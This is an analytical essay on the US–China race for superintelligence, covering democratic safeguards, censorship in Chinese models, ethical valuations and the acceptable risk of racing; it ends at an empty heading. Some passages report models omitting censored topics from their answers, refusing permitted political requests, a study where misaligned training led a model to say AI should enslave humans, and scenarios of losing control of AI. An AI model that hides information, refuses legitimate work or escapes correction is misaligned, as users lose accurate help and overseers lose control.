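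But elections are a much better safeguard against a slow slide into authoritarian rule than against a sudden seizure of power, because they take place on fixed dates and control of a superintelligence could be settled between them. Suppose it is settled during a six-month period that could begin at any time. The chance that a congressional election falls within that period is 25%, and for a presidential election it is 12.5%. Even after an election, new members of Congress wait two months to take office, and Trump will remain president until January 2029 unless two-thirds of the Senate votes to remove him.

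The courts have a more mixed record. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard around Chicago against the wishes of the governor of Illinois, and he soon announced that he was withdrawing the troops. In February 2026 it struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law, with two of his appointees in the majority. He announced new tariffs under a different law the same day. The government followed the letter of both rulings. But American courts depend on officials to carry out their decisions, so they would be much weaker against a president whose machines could do the officials' work.

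State governments can resist Washington because they have their own laws, police and elections. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Democrats have since won a majority of governorships for the first time since 2010, so he may face more resistance. States can regulate AI companies within their borders, but they could not disarm a federal superintelligence.

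The clearest test of the companies came in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a serious penalty usually aimed at firms with ties to hostile countries. A federal judge temporarily blocked much of this in March. Anthropic's refusal and its success in court would both be hard to imagine in China. But OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, though it said the deal included similar limits. When several companies can supply the same technology, no single one can impose its conditions on the government for long. A sole supplier would have real power to refuse, but its head would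 also be one of the people most able to stage a coup.

Employees can also refuse. Jackson Wagner asked in the thread whether anyone at a Chinese laboratory had resigned over safety, as several people had at OpenAI, or had resisted military work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company let the contract expire. But in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Such protests work because companies need skilled staff, so they will work less well as AI does more of the research.

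Whistleblowers have gained some protection and lost some. A California law of September 2025 protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Earlier that year, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate complaints inside federal agencies. The press has come under pressure too. In September 2025 ABC took the comedian Jimmy Kimmel off the air after the head of the federal communications regulator threatened broadcasters, then brought him back within a week because of public outcry. The next month, most major news organisations gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new restrictions, but kept reporting on the armed forces. Reporters can reveal a plot, which may be enough if voters, judges or soldiers can still stop it.

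Since 2025, the most effective resistance has come from people the government could not easily replace or ignore. American democracy may depend more on how soon AI can replace them than on who wins any particular election.

### When would an American lead still be better?

A simple model shows how much depends on whether American democracy would survive. Suppose a country's lead ends either in a liberal future, worth 1, or in narrow rule, meaning permanent rule by one person or a small group, worth 0.6. The probability of narrow rule is 0.95 under a Chinese lead and 0.4 under an American one. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones.

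The expected value of a Chinese lead is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62. For an American lead it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, which is 0.22 higher. If *p* is the probability that an American lead results in narrow rule, the gap is 0.4 × (0.95 − *p*):

| Probability of narrow rule after a US lead | Value of a US lead | Advantage over a Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
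| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | 0 |

An American lead is better as long as American democracy is more likely to survive than Chinese one-party rule is to end. That isn't a demanding condition, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the United States meets it. But the size of the advantage depends heavily on how likely American democracy is to survive, so someone who considers an American dictatorship very likely should care only slightly which country wins.

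The advantage also depends on the value of narrow rule. If narrow rule were worth only 0.1, because a permanent dictator would waste or spoil almost everything, the advantage in the original example would grow from 0.22 to about 0.5. If it were worth 0.9, the advantage would shrink to 0.055. People who agree about the risk to American democracy can therefore still disagree about the size of the advantage.

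So far, the model treats a Chinese and an American dictatorship as equally bad. Suppose instead that a Chinese one is worth 0.4 and an American one is still worth 0.6. The party's conduct in Xinjiang is a reason to expect a difference like this. A Chinese lead is then worth 0.43, and an American lead is better by 0.41. An American lead would still be better by 0.19 if the chance of narrow rule were 0.95 in both countries.

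But an American dictatorship could be worse than a Chinese one. The CCP already has ways of sharing power among its leaders and a large organisation that expects to govern. An American would have to overthrow the constitution to get the same power, and someone willing to do that may be unusually ruthless. He would also face millions of armed citizens used to elections, and might repress them harshly. If his rule were worth 0.4 and the party's 0.6, an American lead would be worse than a Chinese one whenever the chance of narrow rule in the United States exceeded about 63%.

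The model also provides a test of the warning in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing could defeat its own purpose. This example uses the original values and assumes that the United States has a 70% chance of leading if it proceeds carefully and an 80% chance if it starts a secret crash programme. If the risk of narrow rule is 40% in either case, the programme raises the expected value of the future from 0.774 to 0.796. But if the programme's secrecy and haste raise that risk to just 47%, the gain disappears, and at 60% the expected value falls to 0.732.

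### People with a vote in neither country

Even if American democracy survived, a US-led order would not be democratic for most of the people living under it, because they could not vote for the president whose decisions governed them. Democracies have ruled other peoples before. British voters, not Indians, chose the government that ruled India during the Bengal famine of 1943, in which about three million people died. Today the three million people of Puerto Rico are American citizens, but they can't vote for president and have no voting member of Congress.

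American elections do give foreigners some indirect protection when their interests overlap with those of American voters. Anger about prices, tariffs and the war with Iran helped Democrats win in November. The tariffs also hurt foreign exporters, and the war hurt Iranians far more than Americans, so the result may help both groups. But voters tend to turn against wars in which their country loses lives and money. If robots did the fighting and AI had made the country enormously rich, a war could go on for years without troubling most Americans.

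American military protection has coexisted with both democracy and dictatorship. In a comment on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, lemonhope asked Tomás B. whether he lived in a country with an American military base, and whether he was freer than the average Chinese citizen. Many people in such countries would answer yes to both. Germany and Japan have had American troops for eighty years and are among the freest countries in the world. But American troops were also in South Korea throughout its decades of military rule, and it was mostly South Koreans who brought democracy there. The US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters in Bahrain, a monarchy that jails its critics.

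Another commenter, Ben, preferred American ideals. But like Kissinger, he thought Americans wanted to apply them everywhere, and he feared this made worldwide domination by a single power more likely under the United States. Trump's speech in Riyadh suggests that the present government has little interest in spreading American ideals. A later government might try again, and with a superintelligence it could succeed where earlier attempts failed.

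Polls don't show clearly which power people in other countries would choose. Gallup's surveys in more than 130 countries found that a median of 31% approved of American leadership in 2025, down from 39% a year earlier, and 36% approved of Chinese leadership. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about the countries instead of their leadership, and found that a median of 49% viewed the United States favourably across 24 countries, and 36% viewed China favourably across 25.

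A 2018 survey in which Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they would prefer the United States or China as the world's leading power came closer to the question of world order. A median of 63% chose the United States and 19% chose China. Yet respondents had more confidence in Xi than in Trump, by 34% to 27%. Many people apparently distrusted the American president and still preferred an American-led world, perhaps because they expected him to leave office. Opinion may have changed since then, and Pew didn't ask about a world leader with a superintelligence, who might be impossible for Americans or anyone else to remove.

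For many people outside the United States and China, the best outcome might be that neither country wins outright. During the Cold War, India accepted American food aid and had the Soviet Union build it a steelworks at Bhilai. A government that can turn to a rival superpower has some influence over how each one treats it, even though its citizens can't vote in either country. It would lose most of that influence if one country gained a decisive lead, even if that country were a democracy.

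## Do AI systems carry the values of the country that builds them?

A superintelligence's values could come from its developers as well as from whoever controlled it. The developers might give it moral and political views, on purpose or by accident, and these could affect how it carried out orders or what it did when nobody gave any. Today's Chinese models follow the Communist Party's line on Chinese politics much more closely than American models do. On other subjects the differences are less consistent and often depend on the company or the language as much as on the country.

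### How values get into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of books, websites and forum posts, and picks up facts and common opinions from the text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by paying people to rate its answers and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters preferred. Raters in Chengdu may prefer a different answer from raters in Ohio about whether a son must support his elderly parents. Developers can also write down principles and have another AI system grade the answers against them.

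Governments can influence each of these steps by law, for example by banning certain sources of text or requiring certain answers. Companies can also add a filter, a separate program that blocks forbidden questions or answers. Filters usually run on the company's computers, so people who download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can avoid the filter by running the model themselves. They still get whatever the model learned in training.

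A government can even influence foreign models without giving anyone an order. Chinese state media produce much of the political text available in Chinese, and censors have removed a lot of what disagrees with it. American companies train their models on some of what remains. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that researchers got more Beijing-friendly answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese than in English.

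### What China requires

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of 12 that includes patriotism and harmony. They also ban content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before it opens to the public. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia.

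A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the test. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another. The second list includes questions about China's political system and history, so the model has to give political answers that officials will accept, rather than refuse everything political. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

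Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the regulator also sends its own teams to audit models, focusing on politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator had several companies tighten their filters, and one, BaiChuan, stopped using questionable sources of training data. The China Media Project (2025), citing data from the non-profit SpeechMap, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528, released that May, was the company's most strictly controlled model so far. On sensitive questions, it tended to give template answers that read like government statements.

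### American orders and company principles

The US government has no equivalent list of values for chatbots. The closest thing is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, and requires those models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of dogma, and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can easily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these requirements into their contracts and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026.

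The order could affect the AI everyone uses, since companies would rather not maintain a separate model for federal customers. It also isn't neutral, because it singles out ideas that Trump's opponents tend to hold. But an American company that disagrees can give up federal contracts and keep selling to the public, whereas a Chinese company that fails its assessment can't offer its service to the public. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that refusing the American government can still hurt a company.

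American companies mostly write their own principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since, ranks OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from businesses, then instructions from users. It asks models to be objective on contested political questions and not to push an agenda. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies more on the model's judgement. It asks Claude, the company's model, to be honest and ethical, and to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A Chinese company could hardly publish a document telling its model when to refuse the Chinese Communist Party. But Anthropic's constitution doesn't cover some of the company's special-purpose models, and any company can rewrite its principles.

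A company can also change a model's politics quickly. In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI told its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and within days Grok posted praise of Hitler. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction.

### What Chinese models refuse to do

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8%. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

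The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one of them whose tested version predated the Interim Measures. This suggests the rules made a difference, but this is only one model, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved the cause.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more precise test on newer models, including DeepSeek, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Some requests were about organising other people, and others only about expressing an opinion. These are the results in English for four models from each country:

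| Share of requests refused | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|
| set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| set in a fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| only expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

For example, Kimi produced a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers swapped in Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The American models also refused more often when the setting was China, perhaps because someone who organises a petition in Beijing risks arrest. The same concern might explain some of the Chinese models' refusals, but probably not most, since those models refused 42% of requests that only criticised a government and didn't ask for help organising anyone.

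Research on Chinese social media finds that censors tolerate a fair amount of criticism but quickly suppress attempts to organise. The Chinese models follow the same pattern more crudely, and they refused 54% of requests to organise people in *support* of the government. They could generally tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four models correctly labelled 95% of the plain criticism as not mobilising anyone. One likely explanation for the cruder pattern is that a developer gets into more trouble for allowing too much than for refusing too much.

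The same models refused outright less often in Chinese than in English, but 23% of their political answers in Chinese were evasive, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would therefore overestimate how much help Chinese users get.

### What their answers leave out

DeepSeek's R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which makes some omissions visible. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had removed. Only 12 requests produced an error or a blank reply. In another 72 cases, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's key words. This never happened with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

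Qiu and colleagues also fed R1's reasoning into another DeepSeek model, V3, to estimate what R1 would have answered without interference. Words such as "transparency", "objective" and "government" often appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. This comparison is weaker evidence than the 72 answers that dropped their topic, because V3 is a different model and two answers to the same question always vary somewhat. The researchers also saw signs of propaganda in R1's use of words common in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. This too is less convincing, because those words included "innovation" and "influence", which are common everywhere.

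An omission is hard to notice when the model doesn't show its reasoning. Jasser (2026), in *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, asked the Kimi K3 app to build a program to teach people about major protests in history. The program covered England's Peasants' Revolt, Gandhi's Salt March, the Arab Spring and Black Lives Matter, but nothing from China. A student using it would have had no reason to suspect a gap, though this was a single test.

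In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to measure how often Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models did. The rates were fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1's were 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

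In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. NIST's report on a newer model, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), covers only capability and cost.

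CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Independent researchers have found much the same pattern, so there is no particular reason to doubt the numbers. But CAISI looked only for Chinese official claims, so its reports don't show how often American models repeat the US government's claims.

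Researchers disagree about how much the language of a question affects a chatbot's answer. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin from over 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots. CAISI found large differences between languages, and Pan and Xu found small ones. The tests covered different models and questions, and a chatbot on a company's website may have filters that the downloadable model lacks.

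### Views on everything else

Most of these studies test answers about China, the subject on which the party's rules are strictest, so they can't show that Chinese models have different values in general. But some official positions also appear in answers about other countries. When researchers asked DeepSeek about Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, it added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue", according to CEPA, an American think tank. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared 7,200 answers from R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high and found more propaganda and more hostility to the United States in R1's. Chinese chatbots also often repeat false claims about Taiwan, but NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found them more dependable on ordinary social media hoaxes.

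In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2026), Maarten Buyl and colleagues had models describe thousands of political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Western and Chinese models differed on people involved in geopolitical conflicts. But Western models also differed from one another, especially on inclusion and social inequality.

American users notice such differences. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked some 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans thought most models leaned left, but they saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, even though the two companies are less than an hour's drive apart.

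There is less evidence on moral judgement, and it is more surprising. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes, then inferred how much the models valued each outcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. The model couldn't call the lives equal, so the figure may exaggerate a weak tendency, but it gives little sign that GPT-4o favours Americans. The study also included Chinese models, and the more capable models made more similar choices, which the researchers suggested could be due to similar training data.

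### How national are the differences?

Chinese and American developers train on much of the same material. Chinese models learn from large amounts of English text, some of which comes from American models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's statement that the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't collect these answers on purpose. If so, its models would have absorbed some American habits by accident, much as American models absorb some of Beijing's views from Chinese text.

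Differences between companies can also hide a national difference or create the appearance of one. Liu and colleagues compared refusals of harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with refusals of other harmful requests. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for the political requests. That 18-point difference could easily be chance, because about 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least that large. It also vanished when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, two permissive American models.

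American models also withhold political information. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found censorship in all three groups, mostly on topics relevant to the developer's home audience. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that major American models often refuse to criticise Xi and other authoritarian leaders but readily criticise democratic ones. If that is right, American models criticise these foreign rulers less readily than American leaders, although no American law requires them to.

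These are strong objections to the general claim that models have Chinese or American values, but they do little to explain the refusals about China. Shared English text would make the models more alike, and differences between companies can't explain why the same Chinese models helped with a petition in one country and refused in another. The evidence on Chinese politics points to the Chinese government's rules as the cause, although no study has isolated their effect.

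### What can today's models tell us about superintelligence?

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Mitchell Porter suggests asking current models what they would do with nearly unlimited power. This test is simple to run, but the answers would be hard to interpret because developers can easily change a model's politics. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 on about 40,000 prompts and released a version that would discuss subjects censored in China.

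Censorship may not carry over when one model is trained on another's answers. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports a test by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. DeepSeek V4 Flash had claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but a model that CTGT trained on its outputs acknowledged them. An earlier paper, cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), found that R1's censorship did carry over to models trained this way. CTGT built its model for financial reasoning, so its training examples may have contained few political answers.

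Under intent alignment, the model's political opinions would hardly matter. An obedient superintelligence would tell Xi what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 if he asked, and the party could still give citizens a separate system that refused to answer. The refusals of today's Chinese chatbots are therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese superintelligence would value. They are better evidence that the party can make companies build what it wants, which bears on who would control a superintelligence.

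American companies have more freedom than Chinese ones to write principles for their AI that their own government dislikes. A superintelligence that refused to help anyone seize power could protect democracy better than any court. But the people who trained it could retrain it, unless they had given up that ability, and then they couldn't correct its mistakes either.

The model's own values would matter much more if its controllers let it use its judgement or lost control of it. Some of today's differences would probably disappear even then. A superintelligence could work out what happened at Tiananmen in 1989 from the surviving evidence, whatever its developers had left out. But learning more facts need not change a system's priorities. A system that treated any unofficial gathering as a threat could know everything about the protests and still think the government was right to crush them.

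Such priorities could last if each generation of AI helped to train the next. If 99% of a bias passed to each new generation, about 90% of it would remain after ten generations, compared with about 35% if only 90% passed on each time. Developers could correct the bias, but only if they noticed it and wanted to.

An AI model trained to leave things out on some subjects could also start doing so on others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. Nobody has shown that training in censorship has a similar effect. If it did, an AI adviser might withhold the most important objections even from a ruler who sincerely wanted to reflect on his values.

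Researchers could learn more by asking models questions on which neither government has told companies what to say, such as whether digital minds can suffer or who should own other galaxies. If Chinese and American models consistently gave different answers, across companies and languages, censorship would be a poor explanation, and the differences would be more likely to outlast the current rules.

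## How much does the difference matter, and what risk would it justify?

Someone who is sure that a US-led future would be better than a China-led one still has to decide how much the difference matters. Hurrying to beat China might make an American lead more likely, but it could also make humans more likely to lose control of AI, and then neither country's values would shape the future. How much extra risk to accept depends partly on how bad a China-led future would be. People who agree on what that future would look like may still disagree about how bad it is, because they care about different things.

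### Four ways to value the same future

In the mild China-led future that OscarD thinks possible, nearly everyone is rich and content, and the party mostly leaves them alone, but they have no say in how it governs.

If welfare is all that matters, this China-led future would be fairly good. OscarD, who takes a fairly utilitarian view, argues that even the persecution of minorities would count for little in the total, because trillions of people may live in the future and he expects nearly all of them to belong to the majority culture if China leads. A critic could reply that the total is high partly because the party would have assimilated the minorities or left them behind, so few of their descendants would exist to suffer. Someone who counts only welfare might still value this future at 0.8, if a US-led one is worth 1.

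A China-led future loses much more value if self-government matters in itself. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. By that standard, a party that had relaxed its control would still dominate its subjects, even if it almost never gave them an order. OscarD accepts that anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake should rate a Chinese future considerably lower than he does. If welfare and self-government each made up half of a future's value, a China-led future that scored 0.8 on welfare and 0 on self-government would be worth 0.4.

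This view favors the United States by a large margin only if other countries keep governing themselves under a US-led order. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if Washington made the important decisions for everyone, a US-led order would also score badly on self-government. It would score 0.04 on that half and 1 on welfare, for an overall value of 0.52, not far above the 0.4 for a China-led order.

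A third view sets no upper limit on how good the future can be. For a total utilitarian, twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good, so a future that leaves most galaxies empty wastes most of what was possible. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls a moral view "easygoing" if many futures come close to the best one, and "fussy" if few do. It argues that most plausible views are fussy, including some that do set an upper limit.

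On a fussy view, a small difference in openness can make a large difference to the value of the future. Suppose that value is the product of ten factors, such as which minds exist, what they experience and how they use the resources of space. If a closed society does 20% worse than an open one on every factor, its future is worth only about 11% as much (0.8¹⁰). If value were the sum of the factors instead, the closed society's future would be worth 80% as much.

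MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses this way of thinking to argue that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter more than making survival more likely. He supposes that we have an 80% chance of surviving this century and that the future, if we do, will be worth 10% of the best achievable. Removing every threat to survival would then add 2% of the best achievable value (0.2 × 10%), while making the future as good as possible would add 72% (0.8 × 90%). Raising the future's value from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as removing all the threats. MacAskill thinks such improvements may be harder to achieve, so he ranks the two aims as roughly equal priorities.

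Losing control of AI belongs to his first category, and the difference between a US-led and a China-led future belongs to his second. But his argument doesn't establish that this difference is large, because an American government could miss a narrow target as badly as a Chinese one. A narrow target also isn't necessarily hard to hit. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but engineers build planes all the time because they are trying to.

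Finally, some people care most about preventing the worst outcomes. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to avoid suffering on an astronomical scale. A forum post, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, argues that futures worse than nothing could easily come about, but that a model that multiplies factors between 0 and 1 can't represent them. MacAskill does consider such futures, and tentatively estimates that suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as happiness.

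With weights like these, the spread of possible outcomes can matter more than the average. Suppose a US-led order has a 95% chance of a future worth 1 and a 5% chance of one worth −1, perhaps because some group is free to torture digital minds, while a China-led order is certain to produce a dull future worth 0.6. The US-led order averages 0.9. If bad outcomes count four times as much, its average falls to 0.75, and if they count ten times as much, it falls to 0.45, below the China-led order's 0.6. But if the China-led order carries the 5% danger instead, the tenfold weight reduces its average to 0.07.

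It isn't obvious which country carries more of this danger. An open society leaves more people free to commit atrocities, while a single ruler could forbid cruelty everywhere or order it everywhere. If the goal is to minimise expected suffering, a 1% chance of hell across the whole universe is as bad as certain hell in 1% of it. But someone who most wants to avoid the very worst case should fear the single ruler more, whichever country he comes from.

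### The break-even calculation

These views lead to different answers about how much risk to take. Let *p* be the chance that humans lose control of AI if the United States doesn't race, and give that catastrophe a value of 0. Let *M* be the expected value of the future if control holds, averaged over an American and a Chinese lead. Without a race, the expected value of the future is (1 − *p*)*M*.

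Racing raises the chance of a US lead by Δ. If a US-led future is worth *D* more than a China-led one, the expected value when control holds rises from *M* to *M* + Δ*D*. But racing also raises the chance of losing control by some amount *r*, so the future as a whole is now worth (1 − *p* − *r*)(*M* + Δ*D*). The most risk worth accepting is the value of *r* that makes the two totals equal:

*r* = (1 − *p*)Δ*D* / (*M* + Δ*D*)

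For example, suppose the existing risk of losing control is 10%, the United States has a 70% chance of leading, and racing would raise that chance to 80%. Suppose also that a US-led future is worth 1 and a China-led one 0.1. Without a race, *M* is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, and the future is worth 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.657. Racing raises *M* to 0.82, so the future would still be worth 0.657 if the chance of keeping control fell to 0.657/0.82, or about 80.1%. Racing would therefore be worth up to 9.9 percentage points of extra risk.

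Here are the results for several values of a China-led future, with everything else unchanged:

| Ethical view | Value of a China-led future | Extra risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| only welfare counts | 0.8 | 1.9 points |
| self-government counts for half | 0.4 | 6.1 points |
| openness matters enormously | 0.1 | 9.9 points |
| a China-led future is worse than none | −0.5 | 19 points |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones, but they show how extreme a judgment someone needs to justify a given risk. To accept ten extra points of risk, one would have to value a China-led future at about 0.09 or less. The last row requires believing that human extinction would be better than a Chinese victory, which is far more than most people mean when they say they would hate to live under the CCP.

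The size of the future doesn't change how much risk the difference would justify. Suppose the best achievable future is worth 1, a US-led one 0.1 and a China-led one 0.08. The gap might represent trillions of happy lives, but the justified risk is still 1.9 percentage points, because losing control would also forfeit the trillions of other lives that either future would contain. Only the ratio between the values of the two futures matters, so the amount at stake in space can't by itself justify a large risk.

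Many of the uncertainties about the two countries bring that ratio closer to 1. In the earlier example, where an American lead had a 40% chance of ending in narrow rule, the two leads were worth 0.84 and 0.62, which would justify only 2.5 extra points. The two futures would also be closer in value if the party's rule eventually ended or its leaders were willing to revise their values. Evidence that the party enjoyed cruelty for its own sake would move the ratio further from 1.

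The acceptable risk also depends on Δ, and ten points may be too high an estimate for most policies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at "maybe 1-2%". This suggests that cutting back on safety wouldn't gain the United States much, though the figure isn't a probability of an American lead. If racing raised the chance of a US lead by only two points, the acceptable risk would be about 0.4 points with a China-led future worth 0.8, and 2.2 points with one worth 0.1. Even if a policy made a US lead certain, the acceptable risk would be only 5.4 points in the first case and 24 in the second.

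The catastrophe might also be worth less than zero, because an AI outside human control could create minds that suffer or keep people alive in terrible conditions. If a China-led future is worth 0.1, valuing loss of control at −0.5 instead of 0 would lower the acceptable risk from 9.9 points to 6.1. Someone who counts the risk of extreme suffering against a China-led future would also have to count it against losing control. People who think we owe something special to those alive today have another reason to be cautious, because losing control could kill nearly all of them.

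The formula stops being useful if a China-led future is worth less than about −2.3. A 30% chance of that future would then outweigh a 70% chance of a good American one, so *M* would be negative and extinction would score higher than leaving things as they are. Anyone who believed this would have a better reason to stop both countries from building superintelligence than to race.

### Would racing make AI more dangerous?

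The calculation assumes that improving the chance of a US lead increases the danger. Some people who want an American lead think it would reduce the danger instead. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei said he wanted to stay ahead because he doubted that China would use powerful AI well and because he thought a close contest would make everyone race. He agreed that China would overtake the United States if American laboratories simply slowed down.

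OscarD similarly argues that a country with a one-year lead could stop for three months to check that its AI is safe without losing that lead, while a country with a one-month lead could not. He also notes that most research on misaligned AI has come from the West. If China did get ahead, its lead would probably be narrow, with both countries rushing to build the next system. One advantage he sees in a Chinese lead is that Beijing would probably have brought its laboratories under central control, reducing competition among them.

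That advantage is also a weakness in the case for an American lead. American companies compete with one another as well as with China, and OpenAI would still worry about Google if China were two years behind. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits its claim that close competition discourages caution, but the competitor could be another American company.

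How a country gets its lead also matters. American labs can speed up, which leaves less time for safety work, or the US government can slow China down, for example by restricting its supply of chips. Slowing China down doesn't directly force anyone in America to hurry, and it might even slow the whole field a little. It could still increase the danger if it convinced China's leaders that they were in a contest for survival.

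Rendall and colleagues expect a race to raise the danger by taking time and staff away from safety research, making governments more secretive, and putting the least careful developer in the strongest position. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on AGI in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If developers disagree about whether a system is safe to release, the most optimistic one is likely to release it, and may be wrong.

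They also expect a race to make war more likely, and the break-even calculation should include that risk to the extent that a war would ruin the long-run future. Neither government could easily measure the other's AI, so both might enter a crisis expecting to win. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, or hand nuclear decisions to machines to save time. Rendall and colleagues admit that neither country would lightly attack a nuclear power over what looked like harmless research. OscarD also finds the effect on war hard to predict, because a side that is far behind might give up or become desperate.

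### What 43 role-played races suggest

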